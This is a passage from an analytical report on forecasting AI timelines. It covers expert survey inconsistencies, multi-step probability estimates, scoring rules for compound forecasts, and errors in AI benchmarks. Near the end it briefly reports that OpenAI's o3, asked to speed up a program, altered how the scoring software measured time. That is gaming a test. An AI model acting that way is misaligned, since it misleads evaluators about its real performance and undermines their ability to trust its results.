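The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. It gave a 10% chance of the first by 2027 and of the second by 2037.

On the face of it, the order is backwards. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. There are also tasks that nobody does for a living. If anything, then, automation of all occupations should come first. Grace and colleagues' earlier surveys had the same problem:

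| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

(The 2138 comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which gives the 2016 figure as 122 years away and calls the two questions "logically similar".)

The gap also appears in the raw answers, listed in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), so the statistical processing did not create it. When asked for the number of years until a 50% chance, researchers gave a median answer of 20 for tasks and 70 for occupations. When asked for the probability within 20 years, they gave a median answer of 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

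This is incoherent only if the researchers took the two questions to be about the same thing, and there are several reasons they might not have.

Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a collapse could therefore give a later date for occupations without contradicting herself. But this can't explain much of the gap. The median researcher gave all tasks a 50% chance within 40 years and all occupations only a 10% chance within 50. Disruption alone could account for that only if she thought a major disruption was about 80% likely.

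Others may have been thinking about when companies would adopt the machines. Their instructions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but that is easy to forget when the phrase "automation of labor" suggests factories without workers. Even Sarma and colleagues, who study such forecasts, describe the occupations question as requiring economic deployment. Grace and colleagues also suggest that people thought of physical work when reading about occupations but not when reading about tasks.

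The order of the questions is another possible cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. These questions are useful preparation for an all-conditions forecast, because the last occupation determines the date. People asked about "every task" without them may have imagined a typical task rather than the hardest one, which would make 2047 too early. Or the examples may have made those who saw them dwell on obstacles, which would make 2116 too late. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the survey.

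Of these explanations, adoption and the preparatory questions seem the most plausible, and both could easily apply at once. A survey could test them by giving people the list of occupations before the tasks question. Small changes in format matter in this survey. For tasks, forecasts reached 50% at 17 years when researchers supplied years for fixed probabilities, and at 34 years when they supplied probabilities for fixed years.

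Adamczewski's solution is to pool the two questions, which gives a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also found that people report the tasks result far more often than the occupations result, so readers mostly see the earlier date. Pooling makes sense if both questions measure the same belief with different errors. If many people took the occupations question to be about adoption, 2073 combines forecasts of two different events and doesn't predict either one.

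All these answers date from late 2023, and a newer round may give different results. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace mentions a 2024 survey with results "coming soon", but Sarma and colleagues still used the 2023 round as the latest large one in early 2026.

### Ten steps to less than 1%

People who know about the conjunction fallacy can make the opposite mistake, breaking an event into many required steps and multiplying their probabilities to get a number that is far too small. Critics say Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, did this in a 2023 forecast.

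Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimated the chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They set the cost limit at $25 an hour and listed ten things that had to happen by 2043:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
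| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% |
| Massive growth in chip and power production | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% |

The product of the ten probabilities is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and asked whether their framework was a trick. They defended it by saying they had used conditional probabilities throughout and had described the steps generally enough to cover different routes. They also thought transformative AGI was substantially more likely after 2043, because the short deadline lowered the probabilities of many of the steps.

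The probabilities of the first five steps multiply to about 1%, so removing every war, pandemic and regulation from the calculation would less than triple the answer. Raising each of the first five to 80% would give 12% with the other five unchanged. Most of the disagreement is about whether 80% is reasonable for steps like these.

### Is it wrong to multiply steps?

Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls this kind of argument the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy". His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

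Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People multiply the probabilities they hold today instead of probabilities conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, and even those who know to condition don't adjust far enough when they only imagine those successes. They also forget that there may be more than one way to reach the outcome. Finally, they prefer moderate probabilities to numbers like 95%, so adding steps to the list always makes the product smaller.

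The last error can arise from small mistakes at each step. If ten steps should each get 90% and a cautious forecaster gives them 80%, she multiplies them to get 11% instead of 35%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite problem. Someone who lists many ways an event could happen, and slightly overestimates the probability of each, can make almost anything look likely.

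Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chances of cryonics was Yudkowsky's other example, replied that his probabilities had been conditional all along. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A former forecaster in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid by the chain rule, but two examples are too few to show how well people estimate those probabilities.

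In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one critic objected that the steps were unnecessarily strict, because great success in one area can make up for weakness in another. He compared the forecast to estimating the chance that the sum of five independent bell-curve variables is above its average. That chance is 1/2, but someone who requires every variable to be above its own average will get 1/32.

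The authors replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, which accounts for correlation. This doesn't fully answer the critic. Better conditional probabilities improve the estimate of the chance that all five variables are above average, but that is still the wrong event if only the sum matters. In this report's terms, the authors had applied the all-conditions rule, while the critic thought transformative AI followed something like an averaging rule. Very efficient algorithms could, for instance, reduce the need for new chip factories. The critic later acknowledged that the paper does consider algorithms much better than the brain in its step on running costs, so the objection applies to only some of the steps.

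Another critic in the same discussion added alternative routes. The original estimate included five events that could derail progress but none that could rescue it. He gave three such rescues a 5% chance each and kept all the other numbers, and the estimate rose from 0.4% to 14.2%. Nearly all of that comes from the 5% figures, which he invented. He also admitted that a world that is off track may be decades behind, which is hard to make up with an economic boom. But even at 1% each, the rescues bring the total to about 3%. An estimate below 1% is therefore very sensitive to any unlikely route that the list leaves out.

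This critic also saw better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better robot control as aspects of a single trend. The authors agreed that such factors were "massively correlated" but said they had allowed for this, since their 46% figure for chip production would have been much lower if they had not assumed that the earlier steps succeeded.

They had not always allowed for it enough. Their 30% risk of derailment by war depended largely on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where much of the world's chip production is. But that step comes after one in which the world has built chip factories on a massive scale, presumably in other places as well. When the critic pointed this out, the authors conceded that they might have stuck too closely to today's distribution of production. It is a good example of how hard it is to imagine the earlier steps as having really happened, even for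 people who are trying. (It makes little difference here, since reducing the risk of war to 5% only raises the final answer from 0.4% to 0.5%.)

A more important disagreement was about what would follow the first success. The authors doubted that AI workers as capable and expensive as people would speed things up much, because companies could already hire more researchers and choose not to. They thought money and computing power would still be the limits. The critic answered that such workers could work day and night, would be easy to copy and would attract enormous investment. If he's right, success at the first step should greatly raise the probability of most of the next four.

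Evidence from 2026 supports the critic on this point. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They now expect that in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company will be able to replace all its human AI researchers with AI and will prefer to. That condition is much easier to meet than doing nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour, and it doesn't require cheap robots. But AI is already speeding up the research behind the first three steps, which contributed most to the 0.4%.

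## How can a compound forecast be scored?

A compound forecast is hard to score even when everyone agrees on what happened. It is usually a single probability for one yes-or-no event, and one outcome is very weak evidence of who forecast well.

Suppose Mira gives a compound event a 10% chance, Tom gives it 30%, and it doesn't happen. Mira had given that result a 90% chance and Tom 70%, so it favours her by only 0.9 to 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two probabilities equally likely to be right should now be 56% confident in Mira's. If the event had happened, that would have been stronger evidence, favouring Tom by 3 to 1, but both forecasters thought it unlikely.

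Favouring Mira by 20 to 1 would take 12 "no" answers in a row on unrelated questions. If 10% is the right probability, some answers will be yes, and reaching 20 to 1 will take about 26 questions on average. Neither of Metaculus's two questions about general AI has resolved in six years.

### What one probability hides

Now suppose that Mira and Tom both give 10% to an event with ten conditions, and AI meets nine of them. Under the all-conditions rule the answer is no, and both get a Brier score of 0.01. But they had very different expectations about the conditions:

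| | Mira | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for each condition | 90% | 30% |
| Brier score on each of the nine met | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Brier score on the one missed | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Average over the ten conditions | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Brier score on the whole event | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Tom would have done better by saying 50% to everything, which scores 0.25.

Mira and Tom were both consistent. Mira expected one of the ten conditions to fail and thought that failures would rarely coincide. Tom expected seven to fail, but he thought the conditions would tend to be met together or not at all, which left a 10% chance of meeting all ten. We can only find out which view was better by asking for a forecast of each condition separately.

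However, separate scores aren't always independent evidence. Tom's nine bad scores may all come from one mistake, such as underestimating AI progress in general. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes giving less weight to highly correlated questions in tournaments, which partly addresses this problem.

The 0.01 may also be less impressive than it looks, because anyone who gives an unlikely compound event a low probability will probably get an excellent score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a standard reference, that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of situations.

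A baseline helps with this. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, scored ten real forecasts of rain at 0.19. A forecaster who had said 30% every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. (Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his numbers are twice the modern ones.)

The choice of baseline matters a lot for compound questions. Metaculus's Baseline score compares a yes-or-no forecast with 50%. Someone who gives a ten-condition question 5% gets about +93 when it resolves no, compared with a site median of +17 in November 2023, but this takes no skill if everyone knew that yes was unlikely. Metaculus's Peer score is more useful here because it compares people who answered the same question.

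### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero, and everyone else scores below zero, so higher scores are better, unlike with the Brier score. The log score is also proper.

The log score differs most from the Brier score at extreme probabilities. A forecast of 99% has a log score of −0.01 if it is right and −4.6 if it is wrong. Raising the forecast to 99.9% barely improves the log score if it is right, but lowers it to −6.9 if it is wrong. The Brier score for a wrong forecast barely changes, from 0.980 to 0.998.

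The difference between the Brier score and the log score matters for compound events because their probabilities are often very small. One forecast gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043. If it does arrive by then, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.992. A forecast of 4% would score 0.922, which is only slightly better even though the probability is ten times as high. Their log scores would be −5.5 and −3.2. Metaculus bases its scores on the log score partly because it wants to forecast unlikely but consequential events.

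The log score can be too severe. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Metaculus therefore accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%. That limit can exclude the correct probability for a compound forecast. For example, ten independent conditions at 50% each have a joint probability of 1 in 1,024, just below the minimum.

The log score also suits lists of conditions for a mathematical reason. The chain rule multiplies conditional probabilities, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The score for a whole combination therefore splits exactly into one score for each condition. Suppose Mira forecasts an exam, a conversation test and a video game, and AI meets the first two conditions but not the third:

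| Condition | Her probability | Result | Probability she gave the result | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 90% | met | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| Conversation, if AI passes the exam | 70% | met | 0.70 | −0.357 |
| Game, if AI passes both | 40% | missed | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| Whole combination | | | 0.378 | −0.973 |

The table shows where she lost points, and about half of her loss comes from the game. Her total would be the same if she had forecast the conditions in a different order.

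The Brier score doesn't have this property. Suppose Mira would have given AI only a 20% chance of passing the conversation test if it had failed the exam. If she forecasts the exam first, her Brier scores on these two successes add up to 0.10. If she forecasts the conversation test first, the same beliefs imply 65% for that test and 97% for the exam once AI has passed it, and her scores add up to 0.12. Both sums are proper scores, but the order of the list could change which of two forecasters with similar scores ranks higher.

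Splitting the score among the conditions requires a probability for the exact combination that occurred. If Mira had stated only her 25% chance that AI would meet all three conditions, her log score would be ln 0.75, or −0.29. Nobody could divide that score among the conditions, because a "no" covers seven combinations.

### Scoring beliefs about correlation

If forecasters give only a separate probability for each condition, they can't be rewarded for knowing how the conditions are related. Suppose Mira and Tom both give 80% to each of ten conditions. Mira thinks the conditions are independent, so her joint probability is 11%. Tom thinks a fast world and a slow world are equally likely, as in the earlier example, so his joint probability is 31%. Their scores on the separate conditions will be identical whatever happens, even though Tom thinks the compound event is almost three times as likely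 as Mira does.

The most complete fix is to ask for a probability for every combination of results. Three yes-or-no conditions have 8 combinations, four have 16 and ten have 1,024. Metaculus's multiple-choice questions would work for a short list, since the probabilities must add up to 100% and the score depends only on the probability given to the option that happens.

In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of AI risk, the Forecasting Research Institute gave superforecasters sets of four questions and asked for the probabilities of particular patterns of results, such as yes to A and B but no to C and D. The researchers wanted to see whether the answers were correlated and how much each question added to the others.

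Nobody will fill in 1,024 boxes carefully. Forecasters could instead give eleven probabilities, one for each number of conditions AI might meet, from zero to ten. These capture everything Mira and Tom disagree about, because neither of them distinguishes between the conditions. They would not capture a belief that two particular conditions tend to be met together.

Conditional questions can test a belief of that kind. Metaculus offers them in pairs, in which users forecast a "child" question twice, once assuming that a "parent" question resolves yes and once assuming that it resolves no. In the example in Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs*, the community gave a 56% chance that Alphabet's market value would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it didn't. These two forecasts and a probability for the parent determine the chances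 of all four combinations of outcomes. Ten conditions form 45 pairs, which take a lot of work to forecast but much less than all 1,024 combinations would.

#### The energy score

The log score gives no credit for being close. If a forecaster expects a model to score 78 and 91 on two benchmarks and it scores 80 and 90, she deserves more credit than someone who expected 40 and 50. Gneiting and Raftery propose the energy score for forecasts of several quantities at once. Written so that lower is better, its usual form is

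E‖X − x‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here x is the list of actual results, X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast, E means the average over draws, and the double bars mean straight-line distance. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the actual results. The second is half the average distance between two draws, and subtracting it keeps the score from penalizing forecasters for reporting their uncertainty honestly.

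The energy score also works for yes-or-no conditions if each is coded as 1 when met and 0 when missed. Suppose Mira and Tom both give each of two conditions a 50% chance of being met. Mira thinks the conditions are independent, and Tom is sure that AI will meet both or neither.

| Result | Mira's energy score | Tom's energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Both met, or neither | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Only one met | 0.43 | 0.65 |

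Their Brier scores on the separate conditions are all 0.25, so only the energy score shows the difference between them. It also penalizes errors less severely than the log score, which would give Tom minus infinity if AI met only one condition. But the energy score depends on the choice of units. If one benchmark runs from 0 to 100 and another from 0 to 1, the second will barely affect the score.

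Even a good score needs enough results to distinguish between forecasters. The correlation in Tom's fast and slow worlds is so weak that, if he is right about it, the log score would need about 330 unrelated pairs of conditions to favour him over Mira by 20 to 1. With lists of ten conditions, it would need about ten unrelated lists. AI forecasting doesn't have that many, so people will have to judge most claims about correlation by the arguments for them.

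#### Markets in combinations

In *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003), the economist Robin Hanson describes a market he designed to let many people build a single forecast of all the combinations. The market starts with a probability for every combination, and anyone can change any of them. Anyone who makes a change receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced.

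Suppose a market puts the probability of a compound event at 20%, and Mira, who believes it is 30%, moves it to 30%. With the log score and a scale of $100, she wins 100 × ln(0.3/0.2) = $41 if the event happens and loses 100 × ln(0.8/0.7) = $13 if it doesn't. She expects to gain about $3 if her probability is right. The market's sponsor takes the other side of the bet, so she doesn't need to find someone else to do so. If Tom later moves the probability to 10%, his score depends on the change from 30% to 10%, and the sponsor pays only for the difference between the starting forecast and the last one.

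Allowing bets on combinations doesn't increase the sponsor's subsidy. For ten conditions that start at 50% each, the sponsor can lose at most $693, whether it runs ten separate markets or one market in all 1,024 combinations.

The log score has another advantage in these markets. If someone bets that it will rain on Tuesday given that it rains on Monday, the bet leaves the probability of rain on Monday unchanged. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves that only log scoring guarantees this. A robotics expert could therefore bet on whether a system that passes the exams will also assemble the model car, without changing the forecast for the exams.

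The difficulty is computation. Hanson thought exact calculation was practical for about a dozen variables with a few values each, but infeasible on the computers of 2003 for about thirty yes-or-no variables, which have about a billion combinations. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008) proved in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* that exact pricing is "#P-hard" even when traders can make only very simple bets. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast general method for that. Papireddygari, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved the same for a different kind of automated market in *Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers*, and offered a method for approximating the prices in some cases. If prices are approximate, traders who find a pattern in the errors can repeatedly take money from the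 sponsor.

This hardly matters for most compound AI forecasts, because a computer can easily keep track of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions. It becomes a problem again if the market also covers dates, because ten conditions that could each be met in any of ten years, or later, have about 26 billion combinations. But a shortage of traders who know something about the combinations seems a more likely obstacle than a shortage of computing power.

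### Why partial credit backfires

An organiser should compare the stated joint probability with 1 if every condition is met and with 0 otherwise, even though it seems unfair that meeting nine conditions out of ten then counts for no more than meeting none. Comparing it with the share of conditions met would change what forecasters should report.

Suppose Mira gives each of four conditions an 80% chance and thinks they are independent. Her probability that all four will be met is then 41%. If her score is the squared difference between her report and the share of conditions met, she should report 80%, the share she expects. Her expected score is then 0.04, compared with 0.19 if she reports 41%. With ten conditions, her joint probability falls to 11%, but her best report is still 80%, so readers who took it for the chance of meeting every condition would greatly overestimate that chance.

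In 1950, Brier worried about weather forecasters who were tempted to "play the system" and predict something other than what they expected. He wanted a scoring method that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way".

A simple way to give partial credit honestly is to ask for more probabilities. Mira can state her joint probability and her probability for each condition, and the organiser can score each against its own outcome and add up the results. A sum of proper scores is still proper, provided the organiser fixes the weights in advance. That guarantee is lost if the organiser decides after the event to give the conditions more weight because the compound forecast failed so narrowly.

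### Scoring a date

A forecast that spreads probability over dates contains a yes-or-no forecast for every possible deadline. If a forecaster gives 30% by the end of 2030 and 45% by the end of 2032, each of those probabilities has a Brier score once the date is known. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all deadlines:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ T})² dt

F(t) is the forecast probability that the event happens by time t, T is the date on which it happens, and 1{t ≥ T} is 1 from that date on and 0 before it. A lower CRPS is better, and it is measured in units of time. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, her CRPS is the number of years by which she was wrong.

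Suppose AI meets the last condition at the start of 2033, and three people had made these forecasts (the uncertain ones follow a bell curve):

| Forecast, start of year | CRPS in years |
|---|---|
| 2030, no uncertainty | 3.0 |
| 2030, standard deviation 1 year | 2.4 |
| 2032, standard deviation 4 years | 1.0 |

Metaculus instead uses a version of the log score, which depends on the probability density a forecaster assigned to the actual date. Unlike the CRPS, it ignores near misses. Suppose someone puts half of her probability on 2028 and half on the 2040s, and the event happens in 2030. She gets some credit under the CRPS for placing half of her probability within two years of the event, but almost none under the log score.

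Some statisticians argue that a score should count only the probability near the true value, while many weather scientists want credit for coming close. For AI dates the CRPS, which gives such credit, seems preferable, since a delay of a few months in running a test can move the official date. But it can't handle a forecast of "never" without a cut-off. Metaculus gives each question a last date and scores any later outcome as a yes-or-no question about whether the event would happen after that date.

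The CRPS is also the energy score for a single quantity. Someone who forecasts separate dates for the exam, the game and the model car can therefore get one energy score, in years, for all three, and that score will depend partly on whether she expected the dates to be close together.

### Questions that stay open for decades

A date forecast can be partly scored before the event happens. For example, the weak question did not resolve by November 20, 2025, so the 25% that Metaculus users had given that deadline has a Brier score of 0.0625. A forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025. More generally, a grader can add up the CRPS over the deadlines that have already passed. The grader should choose the cut-off date in advance, because grading as soon as something happens gives too much weight to the forecasts made just before it.

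Metaculus deals with a related problem when a question resolves early. It averages each user's score over the whole period from opening to scheduled close. If the event happens halfway through, the second half counts as zero, so a forecaster who was right from the beginning can get a disappointing score.

When a question resolves early, Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero so that forecasters do best by reporting their honest probability. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first year and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance at the end of the second. The honest forecast at the start is 36%. If Metaculus averaged scores only over the time before resolution, the first-year forecast would make up the whole score when the event came early but only half otherwise, and the forecaster's best report for the first year would be 47%. Scoring the remaining time as zero brings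 the best report back to 36%.

These methods don't help much with questions about the distant future. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) is a set of ten questions about AI risk with an end date of July 1, 2100, and most of the people who answer will have died by then. The questions come from the study by McCaslin and colleagues, who looked for near-term events that would change people's minds about a distant one. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how much it would change their forecast of extinction.

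The study rates each near-term question by its "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects learning the answer to improve her log score on a distant question. Suppose she gives general AI by 2050 a 50% chance, and gives AI a 40% chance of passing some test by 2028. A pass would raise her 2050 forecast to 70%, and a failure would lower it to 37%. The expected improvement in her log score is only 8% of what she would gain by learning the answer about 2050 itself.

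The questions in the study mostly did worse. By the superforecasters' ratings, the best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the response being ineffectual, scored 6.3% of the maximum. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites scored 0.28%, and one about a well-known bet on the Turing test scored 0.27%. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

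These ratings come from only eight people making difficult judgements, often very quickly, so the exact ratios don't mean much. They also measure what would change a forecaster's mind about extinction, and a Turing test might be much more informative about general AI. But they suggest that good short-term results are a poor substitute for the outcome. The near question's resolution shows whether the forecaster was right about that question, but not whether she should have moved from 50% to 70%.

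McCaslin and colleagues suspect that most of the highest-value questions are compound. Of the 25 questions from their interviews about AI alignment (whether AI systems do what people intend), ten combined different themes, eight of them with "and". Adding a second condition can turn a weak warning sign into a stronger one, but it also makes a yes answer less likely, and an event that almost never happens is little use as a signal. The question writers sometimes dropped conditions for that reason.

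### Conditions that never occur

For a conditional pair, Metaculus scores only the branch that matches what happened to the parent. If Bing doesn't reach a 5% market share, nobody gets a score for the 56%. This rule is still proper, because a forecaster can't improve her expected score by misreporting the unused branch. But it gives her little reason to think hard about an unlikely branch. If the parent has a 4% chance, a mistake in that branch lowers her score on average by only 4% as much as it would in an ordinary question.

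In the ten-step forecast of transformative AGI, the fourth step can be scored only if the first three succeed, and the forecasters give that a 4% chance. The tenth can be scored only if the first nine succeed, which they give a 0.4% chance. If the forecasters are right overall, most of the reasoning behind their forecast will never be tested.

Conditional forecasts can be useful before anyone scores them. In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI had first outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI would reach that level, rather than about what would follow. If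 AI doesn't reach it, the conditional forecasts can't be scored, but they will still have helped identify that level as a milestone to watch.

### When annulment depends on the outcome

An unused branch doesn't harm the other scores, because the question was about a conditional probability. But if a platform is more likely to annul a question when the true answer is yes than when it is no, or vice versa, honest forecasts no longer get the best scores.

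The all-conditions rule makes this likely. One clear failure settles a question as no, even if nobody can check the other conditions. A yes requires a usable result for every condition, so problems with a single test can lead to annulment. Suppose the true joint probability is 40% and the platform annuls 30% of the questions that should resolve yes, but none of the others. Out of 100 questions, 28 resolve yes and 60 resolve no. A forecaster who knows this should report 28/88, or 32%, although she believes the true probability is 40%.

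The bias can also be upward. If a developer publishes a result only when its system succeeds, and the platform annuls the question when there is no result, questions that would have resolved "no" are never scored. Forecasters can then improve their expected score by reporting probabilities higher than they believe. Any later check of whether 40% forecasts came true 40% of the time will also be misleading, because it leaves out the annulled questions.

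The same thing happens when someone grades only the questions that have resolved so far. A question with a 2040 deadline can resolve yes before then, but it can't resolve no until the deadline. For years, nearly all the resolved questions will therefore have resolved yes, and the most optimistic forecasters will look best.

Question writers can avoid some of this by tying annulment to facts that don't depend on what AI can do, such as the closure of a testing organisation. Otherwise, they can make annulment a third outcome, so that the probabilities of yes, no and annulled add up to 100%. Mira would then report 28% for yes, 60% for no and 12% for annulled, and a reader could see both how likely she thinks a yes is and how much she doubts that anyone will be able to confirm it.

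## How do test errors add up when every condition must be passed?

Test errors can also make a question resolve incorrectly. A false fail is when a system has the capability but fails the test, and a false pass is when it lacks the capability but passes. Both are common in AI benchmarks, and they combine very differently when a system must pass every test.

### Luck in a single test

Suppose a condition requires 90% on a test of 500 questions, or 450 right answers. The 500 questions are a sample of all the questions the test could have included, and a model's true accuracy is the share of that larger pool it would get right. A model with a true accuracy of exactly 90% passes 54% of the time, slightly more than half because a score of exactly 450 counts as a pass. A model needs a true accuracy of about 92% to pass 95% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 88% has a 9% chance of passing.

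This kind of error shrinks as the test grows. With 2,000 questions, a model would need an accuracy of only about 91% to pass 95% of the time. Luck is therefore a fairly small problem for long written exams, but a serious one for tests made up of a few hard tasks.

METR's time horizon estimates show how large this error can get. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had forecast the best horizon at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. All three numbers lie inside the interval for a single model released soon afterwards. A question about METR's published estimate can still be resolved, but the measurement can hardly distinguish a cautious forecast from a bold one.

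The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Understanding AI explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In January METR had expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer. That reduced the upper limit for the previous model, Opus 4.5, from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times, but for Opus 4.6 the upper limit was more than five times the central estimate.

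Even for models well within the suite's range, METR considers the choice of tasks a major source of error, often a factor of two in both directions. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably.

The confidence intervals also omit some errors. METR treats its human completion times as exact, and when ErnestScribbler allowed for their uncertainty, the intervals became 14% wider. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that tasks of the same length also vary a lot in difficulty. The hard ones lower a model's success rate more than the easy ones raise it,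 and by this analysis METR's 80% horizons are too high by about a factor of ten.

### Faulty questions

Wrong answer keys are worse than bad luck in one respect, because a longer test doesn't reduce their effect if the same share of its answers is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong on 25 of 500 questions, and a model never gives any of those wrong answers. To reach the passing score of 450, it must correctly answer 94.7% of the other 475 questions. The model with a true accuracy of 92%, which passes 95% of the time with a correct key, now passes less than 2% of the time.

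An error rate of 5% is realistic. According to Stanford AI Lab, GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, has one that high. Correcting the errors moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Often the question and answer are fine but the marking is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) examined the first 100 GSM8K questions as marked by a widely used testing system and found about 30 invalid. One was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and the other 28 had grading problems, such as software that doesn't recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format.

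Harder benchmarks can have more wrong answers in their answer keys, since fewer people can check them. jonathanpgabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* cites a finding by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions written by more than 1,000 specialists, were probably wrong. If so, a model with perfect knowledge would score only about 70% on those questions, and a model could reach a forecast's 90% threshold on them only by reproducing many of the mistakes.

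Programming benchmarks have a similar problem. In SWE-bench Verified, models fix real bugs in open-source software, and automatic tests check the fixes. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty tests could explain most of the remaining 19 points.

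A model can pass a faulty test if it has seen the accepted answer in training. According to Blockchain News, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the complete fix for one SWE-bench task when given only the task's ID number. Leaked answers cause false passes, and they can also hide false fails, because a model that has seen the answers can pass faulty tests that a capable model without the leak would fail.

OpenAI switched to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then found problems there too. Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI judged about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks to be broken and stopped recommending it. Some faults make the benchmark too easy. Human reviewers in OpenAI's audit found that 9.4% of tasks had tests that check too little and can therefore accept an incomplete fix, while an automated review found such tests in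 only 4.1%. A forecaster who knows only that about 30% of the tasks are broken can't tell whether scores are too high or too low.

Models also sometimes cheat. METR once asked OpenAI's o3 to make a program faster, but according to jonathanpgabor, the model changed how the scoring software measured time.

### Prompts, tools and budgets

A benchmark score applies to a model in a particular set-up. Before a full evaluation, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that will give it tools, and adjusts that software to remove failures unrelated to ability. Afterwards it checks whether the model was allowed enough tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. METR takes each of these steps because skipping it would cause false fails. The set-up can matter more than anything else discussed so far. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7% on a benchmark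 in one set-up and 99.9% on the same benchmark in another.

Most forecasts are about whether AI *can* do something, so the best reasonable set-up is the relevant one. Testers must find that set-up for every condition. To apply the single-system rule, they must also decide whether one model in ten different set-ups counts as one system.

### Ten tests at once

Suppose a system has all ten capabilities in a compound forecast, and each test detects its capability 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the system has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of passing all ten tests. The other 40% of the time, the compound result is a false fail.

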